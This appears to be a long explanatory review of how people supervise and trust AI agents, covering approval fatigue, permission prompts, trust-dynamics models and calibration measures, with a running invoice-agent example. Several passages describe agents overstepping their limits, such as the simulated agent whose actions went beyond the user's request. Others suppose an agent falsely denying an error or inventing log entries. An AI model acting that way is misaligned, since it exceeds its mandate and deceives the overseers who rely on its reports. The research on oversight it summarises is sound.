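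Counting interruptions misses much of the supervision that developers give coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually by waiting for the agent to finish and then correcting it or reporting a failure. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because these users are early adopters and a language model classified the pushback, but pushback was about ten times as common as interruption. It was also frequent in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, so developers can delegate the coding and still often object to the results.

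Baumann and colleagues also measured acceptance, by checking how much of the agent's code users kept. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything, 65.0% of its code survived, compared with 55.9% where the user and the agent wrote code together. The researchers can't tell whether the agent's work was better or the users checked it less. The fully delegated code introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, which is evidence against the agent's work being better.

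### Approval fatigue

People who face many approval requests may stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic published evidence of this in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

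The article was meant to justify a product change. The company was about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default for many subscribers, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. That is a reason to examine the figures closely, but not to dismiss them.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence on its own because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If three in every 100 commands were harmful, a reviewer who refused exactly those three and one who refused three at random would both approve 97%, but the second would let through nearly every harmful command. The rate also covers only the prompts people see, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

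The comparison with plans is more informative because the same product asks for both approvals. The difference may be partly due to how much each request shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans among the most informative approval requests and raw single-line commands among the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives "python3 setup.py" as an example of a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A user may also reject a plan only because they want the work done differently. The 39% therefore shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they distrust the agent more when it plans than when it acts.

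Anthropic paid for a study of whether 1,053 professional testers would notice a dangerous request. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, so they risked none of their own files when they approved a command to delete some. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured. Developers working on their own projects might refuse more often, or they might be just as careless when nobody is watching.

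It is also unclear whether fatigue caused the fall from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw one planted command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in their sessions. Unless the timing was random, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. That expectation is closer to trust than to fatigue, and it could make her just as inattentive. Researchers could separate the two by giving testers a break or a different agent. A break should reduce fatigue without reducing trust, whereas trust in the first agent may not carry over to an unfamiliar one.

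People refused far more often in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of an agent's work on tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately allowed 96 of 238 of these out-of-scope requests (40.3%) and refused the rest.

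The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to something about programmers. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal, and the prompts described actions in everyday terms. A tester who has approved dozens of routine commands has had much less reason to look for a bad request. Refusal rates depend on how many bad requests people see and how clearly the prompt describes them, as well as on how much they trust the agent.

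Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent nevertheless carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. People's wish to be asked, like the students' wish to approve OpenClaw's emails, is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will refuse.

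### Five reasons for one click

A log records the same approval whether a person trusts the agent or approves for another reason. Suppose at ten to five on a Friday an invoice agent asks Ruth to approve €6,200 for two fridges, and she approves it four seconds later. She may trust the agent to buy fridges. She may also have stopped reading after approving 30 payments that day, or she may want to catch her train. The risk may seem small to her because the supplier always refunds mistakes. Or she may have no alternative, because the firm has closed the old payment system and she does not know how to check the tax on a foreign order.

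Software developers report most of these reasons. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 57.0% were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor. A third (33.6%) had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring", and another, who had three hours to deliver some work, did not read the requests. Stakes also mattered, as 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment.

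*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turn on automatic approval and accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. They delegate everything, but they don't necessarily trust the agent.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as evidence of what the user wants it to approve in future. Their evidence is self-reported, and people may not describe their own habits accurately. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permission requests. That is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of paid testers who refused a dangerous request, although the testers were different people in different conditions.

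Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee was wary of requests to delete files and preferred to do any justified deletion personally. That developer might refuse a request even after agreeing that the file should be deleted.

### Telling the reasons apart

A researcher, or Ruth's employer, needs to know more than whether she approved. The table shows what further evidence would support each explanation.

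| Reason for approving | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Trust | She approves as readily when she is rested and unhurried, and says she expects the payment to be correct |
| Fatigue | She misses more planted errors after a long run of approvals and fewer after a break |
| Haste | Her reviews get shorter near deadlines, however few requests she has seen |
| Low stakes | She checks a €60,000 payment much more closely than a €6,000 one |
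| No alternative | She approves less once a colleague can take the decision, or rates her own ability to judge the payment as low |

Planted errors are the most direct test of whether a principal is checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers harmless but materially incorrect proposals and blocking the proposals before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy allows. For the invoice agent, the firm could plant an invoice for a delivery that never arrived and have the bank hold any payment.

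The firm would need a long time to test one person this way. If Ruth caught seven of ten planted errors, a 95% confidence interval for her true rate would run from about 35% to 93%. More planted errors would narrow the range, but they would also lead her to expect errors and check more carefully than usual. A missed error is also ambiguous, because people may stop checking out of trust or tiredness.

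Review time helps show whether someone checked a request before approving it, though it is better evidence that they didn't than that they did. If Ruth approves a payment in four seconds, she can't have opened the delivery note and compared it with the invoice. If she takes four minutes, she may have compared them carefully or been interrupted by a phone call. Review times are most useful as a series. If she spends 40 seconds on each request in the morning and four seconds in the late afternoon, the shorter times probably don't mean that she trusts the agent more.

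A firm can distinguish trust from indifference by varying the stakes. A single approval shows at most that Ruth's trust exceeded the risk she saw in that payment. If she approves €6,000 without looking but starts checking at €20,000, the firm learns roughly how large a payment she trusts the agent to handle unchecked. In the trust game, the amount the sender chooses provides similar information. The payments compared should differ only in size, because Ruth might check a large order because it comes from an unfamiliar supplier.

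Self-confidence ratings matter most when the principal knows less than the agent. Suppose Ruth approves every foreign invoice and checks every domestic one. From the log, she appears to trust the agent more with foreign invoices, even though it is worse at them. If she also rates her own grasp of foreign tax at 2 out of 10, another likely explanation is that she checks the invoices she understands. The firm could test this by giving her a colleague who knows foreign tax. If she starts sending him the foreign invoices, her earlier approvals were not good evidence that she trusted the agent with them.

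## How trust rises and falls over repeated tasks

Suppose Ruth and Joan both rate their trust in the invoice agent at 5 out of 7 today. Ruth started at 3 and has raised her rating every week, while Joan started at 7 and has lowered hers after the agent made several mistakes. A single questionnaire would make them look the same, although the firm should expect different things from them next month. Several researchers have written equations for trust dynamics, the way trust changes from one interaction to the next. They mostly tested these equations on people supervising simulated industrial plants and robots, so applying them to an agent that pays invoices is an extrapolation.

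### Faults in a pasteurization plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people who ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could leave its controllers on automatic or take over by hand. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that even a brief fault affected trust over several trials. Operators' use of the automatic controllers depended on both their trust in them and their confidence in their own manual control.

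Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model. It calculates trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance and whether a fault occurred. A simplified version, with invented numbers, is

trust = 0.6 × previous trust + 0.4 × performance − 0.2 × fault

Trust and performance run from 0 to 1, and fault is 1 if one occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose trust is 1 and a fault occurs without spoiling the output. Trust falls to 0.80, then climbs to 0.88, 0.93 and 0.96 over the next three trials. The fault lasts one trial, but its effect lingers because each trial's trust includes 60% of the previous trial's trust.

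In this equation, a fault lowers trust by 0.2 whether it happens in the operator's first hour or after ten years. The equation can also give values outside the scale. If trust is at 0.2 and a fault ruins the output, the result is −0.08.

### Inferring hidden trust

Lee and Moray had operators rate their trust. But if the firm doesn't want to question Ruth after every payment, it has to infer her trust from something else. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes OPTIMo, a model that Xu and Gregory Dudek built to infer trust in this way. Their participants watched a simulated drone follow a highway, forest path or coastline, and took over the controls when it strayed.

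OPTIMo divides the interaction into short windows of time and treats trust in each window as a hidden number between 0 and 1. It assigns a probability to every possible value of that number and revises the probabilities in two steps. The first step predicts trust from the robot's performance:

expected trust = previous trust + bias + p × performance + d × change in performance

The researchers estimate the bias, p and d separately for each person from that person's data. The second step compares each possible level of trust with what the person did. An intervention is more likely when trust is low or has just fallen, but it may also have an outside cause, such as a change of route. OPTIMo also uses any ratings the person gives and any button presses that report trust as gained, lost or unchanged.

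In an invented example, the firm thinks Ruth's trust is equally likely to be high or low. She stops 5% of payments when her trust is high and 25% when it is low. If she stops one, the probability that her trust is low rises from 50% to 83%. But if the supplier had just phoned to cancel the order, she would have stopped the payment whether her trust was high or low, so the estimate should hardly change. The model can account for the call only if somebody has recorded it.

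Later evidence can change an estimate of earlier trust. If Ruth approves everything on Monday and cancels half of it on Tuesday, her trust on Monday was probably lower than it seemed. The revised estimate helps a researcher reconstruct what happened, but it comes too late for a decision on Monday.

Xu's data came from 21 people, who each supervised the drone in ten recorded sessions of about a minute. Their trust ratings were strongly related to how often they intervened, and only weakly to how often the drone failed (p = 0.08), which supports including behaviour in the model. When participants repeated the same routes, however, their trust ratings changed while they intervened about as often as before, so the change could not have been detected from interventions alone.

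### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler model that needs only a record of successes and failures and some trust ratings. They designed it to reproduce three earlier findings: trust now depends on trust a moment ago (continuity), failures usually change trust more than successes do (negativity bias), and trust settles as experience accumulates (stabilisation). Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) use these names in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*.

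The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and its mean, a / (a + b), is the predicted level of trust. Each success adds ws to a, and each failure adds wf to b. In the following invented example, Ruth's a and b both start at 2, ws is 1, and wf is 3.

| What happens | a | b | Trust |
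|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth starts using the agent | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Six payments succeed | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One payment fails | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Twelve more payments succeed | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

It takes twelve successes to undo one failure, but negativity bias accounts for only part of this. Even if Ruth gave successes and failures equal weight, with ws and wf both at 1, a failure when her trust is at 0.80 would lower it by 0.07 and a success would raise it by only 0.02, because high trust has further to fall than to rise. A researcher who sees a steep drop after a failure therefore can't attribute all of it to negativity bias. The bias is easier to see when trust is near 0.50, where equal weights would make the rise and the fall the same size.

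The model also explains why trust stabilises as the record grows. If all of Ruth's first 46 payments succeed, a is 48, b is 2 and her trust is 0.96. A failure then lowers it only to 0.91, because it adds three points to b when a and b already total 50. But recovery takes longer after a long run of successes. A trust of 0.96 requires 24 points in a for every point in b, so Ruth needs 72 more successes to offset the three points added to b.

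If the agent succeeds in a fixed proportion r of its tasks, trust eventually settles at

r × ws / (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

With Ruth's weights, trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.75. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.90. More experience with the agent would not bring Ruth and someone with equal weights closer to agreement, because they weight the same events differently.

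### Thirty-nine people and four drones

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' automatic threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants completed 100 trials in about an hour and reported their trust after each one. To predict one person's trust, the researchers estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38 participants. They then adjusted these to fit the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

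The average error of Guo and Yang's model was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang had adapted all three models to use only the record of performance, which removed the interventions that OPTIMo was built to use. It would also have been informative to test a simpler baseline that predicts trust will stay where the person last reported it. That baseline might have done well, since most participants' trust settled early.

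The Beta model still needs people to rate their trust. Its average error was 0.059 when participants gave a rating every two trials and 0.085 when they gave one every 25. The firm would have to ask Ruth about her trust some 30 times a month to match the ten-trial version. Because the model learns from these ratings, any flaws in them also affect its estimates.

Most participants reacted more strongly to failures than to successes. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust in line with the drones' performance until it settled. "Oscillators" had trust that kept fluctuating, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Four people reported very low trust in almost every trial.

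These types are less informative than they sound, because Guo and Yang grouped people partly by how badly the model predicted their ratings. An oscillator is to some extent just someone the model doesn't fit. They may have been reacting to something the model omits, or moving the slider carelessly.

### Early and late failures

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. Suppose Ruth starts with a and b at 2, and the agent gets one of its first ten payments wrong. With her weights of 1 and 3, she finishes at 0.69 whether the failure comes first or last.

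Ruth's average trust over the ten payments is 0.53 if the failure comes first and 0.75 if it comes last. Multiplying this average by the number of payments gives the area under the trust curve, which measures a person's total trust over the period. A questionnaire at the end would miss this difference, even though Ruth might have checked many more payments after the early failure. The area doesn't show whether trust is rising or falling. In the example at the start of this section, Joan's area would be larger than Ruth's, although Joan's trust is falling.

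The time-series equation instead predicts that a fault on the tenth trial lowers final trust by 0.2, while a fault on the first lowers it by only 0.002 because its effect has had nine trials to fade. Researchers could test the two models by giving two groups the same tasks, with the failure on the first trial for one group and on the last for the other.

Existing evidence does not clearly favour either. Most people in the drone experiment changed their ratings more at the start than later, which fits the Beta model. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) cites research showing that people can give extra weight to either the earliest or the latest evidence. The Beta model can't reproduce a lasting effect of either kind.

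A late failure may also divide people. The National Academies committee points to studies of highly reliable automation in which people's trust formed two clusters after a failure, so an average would describe almost nobody. Differences such as a general tendency to trust did not explain the split well. The committee's working hypothesis is that people may switch from looking for reasons to trust a teammate to actively suspecting it. In the Beta model, a failure lowers trust but never changes how a person interprets the next success. But Ruth might well read the agent's logs differently after finding a false entry in one.

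### Half a Bayesian step

Bayesian updating means revising a belief by as much as the evidence justifies under the rules of probability. If an agent has a fixed chance of success on every task, the Beta model with both weights at 1 is Bayesian updating about that chance. Researchers can therefore use the model as an exact standard to compare with people's updating.

Biswas and colleagues made this comparison with 240 American adults recruited online. Each person worked with the same simulated AI on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about images, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. Before each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

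The Bayesian change in this estimate is

(outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of outcomes seen so far including this one, and n is how firmly the person held her initial belief. If her initial belief was 60% and n was 4, a correct first answer should raise her belief by 0.4 / 5, or 8 percentage points. On average, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only 52% of the amount the formula gives, or about 4 points in this example.

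Part of this shortfall may come from how the researchers measured n. They asked participants beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Participants' beliefs therefore moved about half as far as their predictions implied. They may have learned too slowly or exaggerated how much one answer would change their minds. Random error in their predictions would also push the measured figure below its true value.

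Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. The researchers count this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since it was the same AI each time, and doing well at one task is at least weak evidence of competence at another. The carry-over is still a risk for the firm, because Ruth's good experience with domestic invoices could raise her trust in the agent's handling of foreign ones before it has paid any.

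People also differed in their initial belief in the AI. Each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation was associated with an initial belief about 8 points higher. Decisions to delegate depended on both belief in the AI and self-confidence. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. Trust and self-confidence had also jointly influenced the decisions of Lee's operators in the pasteurization plant.

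The experiment was more controlled than most work with an agent. The AI's answers were scripted, every participant learned the correct answer immediately, and a mistake could cost them only part of a bonus of up to £3. The AI's accuracy was also fixed separately for each task, so differences between the tasks may reflect their subject matter as much as the AI's performance.

### Algorithm aversion

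Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the alternative. Biswas and colleagues write that a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayesian updating would justify. This seems to conflict with their finding that people update too little.

The 52% figure is compatible with algorithm aversion. It pools successes and failures, so people could have changed their beliefs very little after a success and much more after a failure. Also, Biswas and colleagues measured a change in belief, while algorithm aversion concerns whether people keep using the algorithm, and a small change in belief can reverse that choice.

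After six correct payments and one wrong one, Ruth's trust in the agent would be 0.73 with equal weights, but it is 0.62 with her actual weights of 1 and 3. If she thinks she would get 70% of payments right herself, she takes the work back, whereas with equal weights she would have kept using the agent. If the agent is really right more than 70% of the time, the firm then makes more mistakes than before.

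The cost of a wrong payment doesn't justify the extra weight, because Ruth's own mistakes would cost the firm just as much. She would have a better reason if the agent's errors were larger or harder to spot than hers, or if this error revealed a wider problem, as a false log entry would.

### Repairing trust

In the Beta model, only further successes restore trust after a failure. An agent can also change how it behaves. Xu built robots that became more cautious when the model inferred a loss of trust, and reported efficiency gains in trials with a simulated drone and a real vehicle. These gains don't necessarily mean that trust recovered, since a person may find a cautious robot easier to supervise without expecting any more of it.

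Agents can also apologize, explain or deny, and the model helps show what each response would have to achieve. Suppose Ruth's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.62 because the agent overpaid a supplier. If the agent apologizes, it accepts responsibility for the failure, so b stays at 5. The apology gives her a reason to expect better only if something has changed, such as a new check on large amounts. Otherwise, any recovery in trust should last only until the next overpayment.

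An explanation can limit how much trust an agent loses after an error. If the agent shows its principal that the scan it misread was blurred, she can trust it less on blurred scans but keep her trust in its work on clear ones. That trust should last until the agent misreads a clear scan. The National Academies committee thinks that information about an AI system's purpose, process and performance can help to repair trust, but adds that explanations may not always be necessary or possible.

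A denial could work best at first. If the agent claims that the supplier billed €4,100 and Ruth believes it, she counts no failure and her trust returns to 0.80. If she later finds the original invoice for €1,400, she counts both the failure and the false denial. An experiment that measured trust only in the minutes after each repair might therefore make denial look more effective than it is. To find out how long a repair lasts, researchers would need to measure trust again after the principal learns the truth and after the next failure.

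### Six months of everyday use

Most of these experiments last about an hour. The hundred trials with the drones are equivalent to ten days of Ruth's invoices. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 respondents.

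| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability of AI (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived data safety (1 to 8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Used AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |

Perceived reliability rose and then levelled off, as the Beta model would predict for people gaining experience. Between the second and third waves, daily use rose by about half but perceived reliability hardly changed, so anyone inferring trust from use would have reported a large increase. Perceived data safety fell throughout. A single trust score would have hidden that people came to see AI as more dependable for their work but less safe with their data.

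The evidence is weak, however. The respondents were volunteers, and some dropped out between waves while others joined, so the averages don't follow the same people. The share of students rose from 43% to 61% after the first wave, which could explain some of the change. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If the first two waves were independent random samples, a 95% confidence interval for the rise in perceived reliability would run from about 0.1 to 1.7 points. The questions were also about AI in general, and the products people had in mind may have improved over the six months.

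### Updates and unseen failures

Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability never changes, but an update can suddenly change an AI agent's ability. Suppose the invoice agent has made 400 correct payments, so that a is 402, b is 2 and Ruth's trust is above 0.99. After an update, it gets 10 of the next 100 payments wrong. The Beta model still estimates her trust at 0.94, because the successes from before the update outnumber the failures after it.

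One remedy is to shrink both counts when the model changes. If the firm divides them by ten, trust starts at the same level, but a single failure lowers it to 0.93 instead of 0.99. The right divisor depends on how much the new version resembles the old one, and Ruth can't determine that from her payment records. It is also unclear whether people discount this way, since Ruth may not know that the model was updated.

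The model also requires somebody to see whether each task succeeded. The drone experiment and the experiment by Biswas and colleagues both showed this immediately, but a firm may not discover a false invoice for months, if ever. Suppose the agent gets 10% of payments wrong, and Ruth notices one in five of these errors and counts the rest as successes. The agent then appears right 98% of the time. With her weights of 1 and 3, her trust settles at 0.94 instead of the 0.75 it would reach if she saw every error.

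Her trust in the agent also affects what she sees. As her trust rises, she is likely to check fewer payments and notice fewer errors, which gives her reason to trust the agent more. If her trust falls so low that she stops using the agent, she sees no more successes, so her trust cannot recover even if the developer fixes the fault.

The basic Beta model also treats all failures alike, so an error of €8 counts as much as one of €8,000. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) avoids this by fitting separate effects for different events as a robot clears a table, so an intervention over a wine glass can affect trust differently from a success with a water bottle. This approach needs enough examples of each kind of event. If an agent rarely makes an €8,000 error, the firm has very little data on how Ruth would react to one.

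## Comparing trust with how trustworthy the agent is

To judge whether Ruth's trust in the invoice agent is calibrated, meaning neither too high nor too low, the firm has to compare her trust rating with a measure of the agent's trustworthiness. Both measures must use the same scale, concern the same task and refer to the same time. Many studies never make this comparison. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust with one general rating, although calibration depends on what the system can do and changes as people gain experience.

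### Making the two measures comparable

Suppose Ruth averages 5 out of 7 on the Jian scale and the agent pays 94% of invoices correctly. The firm can't subtract one figure from the other, because Ruth's score isn't an estimate of the percentage of invoices the agent pays correctly. It could instead ask her how many of the next 100 invoices the agent will pay correctly. If she says 80, her expectation is 14 points too low. Biswas and colleagues asked for percentages of this kind, and *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) also uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of trust.

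A percentage measures only Ruth's view of the agent's competence. She may expect 94 correct payments and still suspect that the agent invents log entries. The firm would have to ask her about honesty separately, for example by asking how often she expects the agent to admit that it couldn't open a delivery note, and then test how often it does.

The measures of trust and trustworthiness also have to cover the same task. In the OpenClaw study, Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students calibrated their trust to each task. But the students rated success themselves, so the study shows that their trust varied between tasks, but not whether it matched the agent's actual abilities.

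Timing matters most after an update. If the developer replaces the model on Monday, Ruth's estimate on Tuesday has to be compared with the new model's results, and there are very few of those yet.

### Right on average

In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 60% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A success scores 1, a failure scores −2, and a task the user doesn't delegate scores 0. Delegating a task with success probability p scores p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. Delegating therefore scores an average of 0.70 on routine tasks and −0.20 on hard ones.

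A user who expects 75% success on every task is exactly right on average. Since 75% is above two thirds, she delegates everything and earns 0.25 a task. Another user knows which tasks are hard, delegates only the routine ones, and earns an average of 0.35 across all tasks.

Two common statistics help to separate these users. Expected calibration error groups tasks by how likely the user thought success was, then compares her average expectation in each group with the success rate:

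calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks × |average expectation − success rate|)

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, which is how well a user can tell successes from failures. It is the probability that the user rated a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

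| Expects on routine / hard tasks | Calibration error | AUC | Delegates | Earns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 75% | 0 | 0.50 | Everything | 0.25 |
| 90% / 60% | 0 | 0.70 | Routine tasks | 0.35 |
| 95% / 50% | 0.075 | 0.70 | Routine tasks | 0.35 |
| 60% / 60% | 0.15 | 0.50 | Nothing | 0 |
| 60% / 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Hard tasks | −0.10 |

The user who expects 75% on every task has no calibration error, but she earns less than the user who expects 95% on routine tasks and 50% on hard ones, even though that user is wrong about both. The formula puts all of the first user's tasks in one group, so her errors cancel out. If the firm grouped them by difficulty, it would find that she is 15 points too low on routine tasks and 15 points too high on hard ones.

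Errors in trust cost money only when they change a decision. In the invented example, raising the expected success rate from 90% to 95% changes no decision, but raising it from 65% to 70% crosses the two-thirds threshold for delegating. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models errors of this size, with an AI that succeeds 65% of the time and workers who put the figure at 70% or 60%. Workers who underestimate the AI do more by hand, which prevents some harmful delegation but also forfeits some of the gains. With the example's payoffs, wrongly delegating a task with a 65% chance of success would lose only 0.05, because 65% is just below the threshold.

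### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People seem to be poor at discriminating between an AI's correct and incorrect answers when they have only the AI's own account to go on. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants' average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

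Participants also overestimated the models on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to better answers would expect too much. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are also old. The finding about explanations may hold up better as models change. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right from wrong, so anyone who, like Miriam, judges an agent by its prose may be misled.

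When the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low, both calibration and discrimination improved, but people's own answers to the questions did not. People mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. When they gave a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. Knowing that an agent is likely to fail is more useful when the principal can skip the task or give it to somebody competent.

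Even an agent that always reported its confidence honestly would be an imperfect guide. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that AUCs for model confidence mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. An alternative is to show users how often the agent has succeeded at each kind of task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether such success rates calibrate trust better than the agent's own statements. It also lists as an open question whether users perceive agents' reliability accurately.

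### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following an AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. This definition depends on hindsight. If Ruth delegates a task with a 90% chance of success and it fails, she relied too much by this definition, even though delegating was the better choice.

Ziyang Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a resulting contradiction. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person should apparently have relied on it more. Yet by the usual definition, most of the loss in the same results came from relying on it too much, that is, accepting its wrong advice. (This is not the Guo of the drone experiment.)

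The framework avoids this by comparing what people earn with what a perfectly rational person could have earned from the same information. It uses four scores:

- **Baseline:** the better result of always following the AI or always following the human's own judgement.
- **Benchmark:** the best result from choosing between them case by case.
- **Constrained benchmark:** the best result for someone who follows the AI as often as the actual user does, but picks the right cases.
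- **Actual performance:** what the user earned.

The user's reliance level is how often she follows the AI when the two disagree. The switch rate also counts only these cases. The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is reliance loss, the performance lost by relying too much or too little. The gap between the constrained benchmark and actual performance is discrimination loss, the performance lost by relying in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline so that results from different experiments are comparable.

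The framework concerns advice, but it also applies to the invented example if not delegating is treated as the equivalent of the human's own judgement. The baseline is then 0.25 and the benchmark 0.35. The table gives the losses per task before division.

| User delegates | Constrained benchmark | Earns | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
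| Half of all tasks, at random | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 90% of routine and 50% of hard tasks | 0.31 | 0.265 | 0.04 | 0.045 |

The user who delegates everything has no discrimination loss, even if she can't tell a routine task from a hard one, because at her reliance level there are no cases left to choose between. If she simply relied less, delegating a random half of all tasks, her earnings would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that measures against one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

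Reanalysing three experiments with the new measures changed the diagnosis in one of them. People had answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the benchmark would, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should have kept their own, so an explanation that lowered everyone's trust by the same amount would not have addressed the main problem.

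In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even choosing perfectly between its judgments and theirs would have improved little on always following the AI. A third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

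The size of the discrimination loss depends heavily on the benchmark. When every case is different, the data can't be used to estimate how often the AI succeeds on a given kind of case. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the observed outcomes as the true probabilities, which gives the rational chooser something close to hindsight and counts some bad luck as human error. They therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and report that their conclusions held.

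### A live gauge of overtrust

The firm might prefer a warning while Ruth is still working. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness during use, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses the difference between the two to label the user's state as overtrust, undertrust or well calibrated. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and the logs contain 144 steps.

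The human score depends mostly on whether the person accepted the chatbot's last answer, and partly on ratings of qualities such as its reliability. The machine score comes from a hidden observer, who also inserts flaws into some of the answers. The observer marks each notable event as positive or negative and rates its severity. The program combines these judgements using Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave part of the evidence undecided between "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". Half of the undecided part counts towards the machine score.

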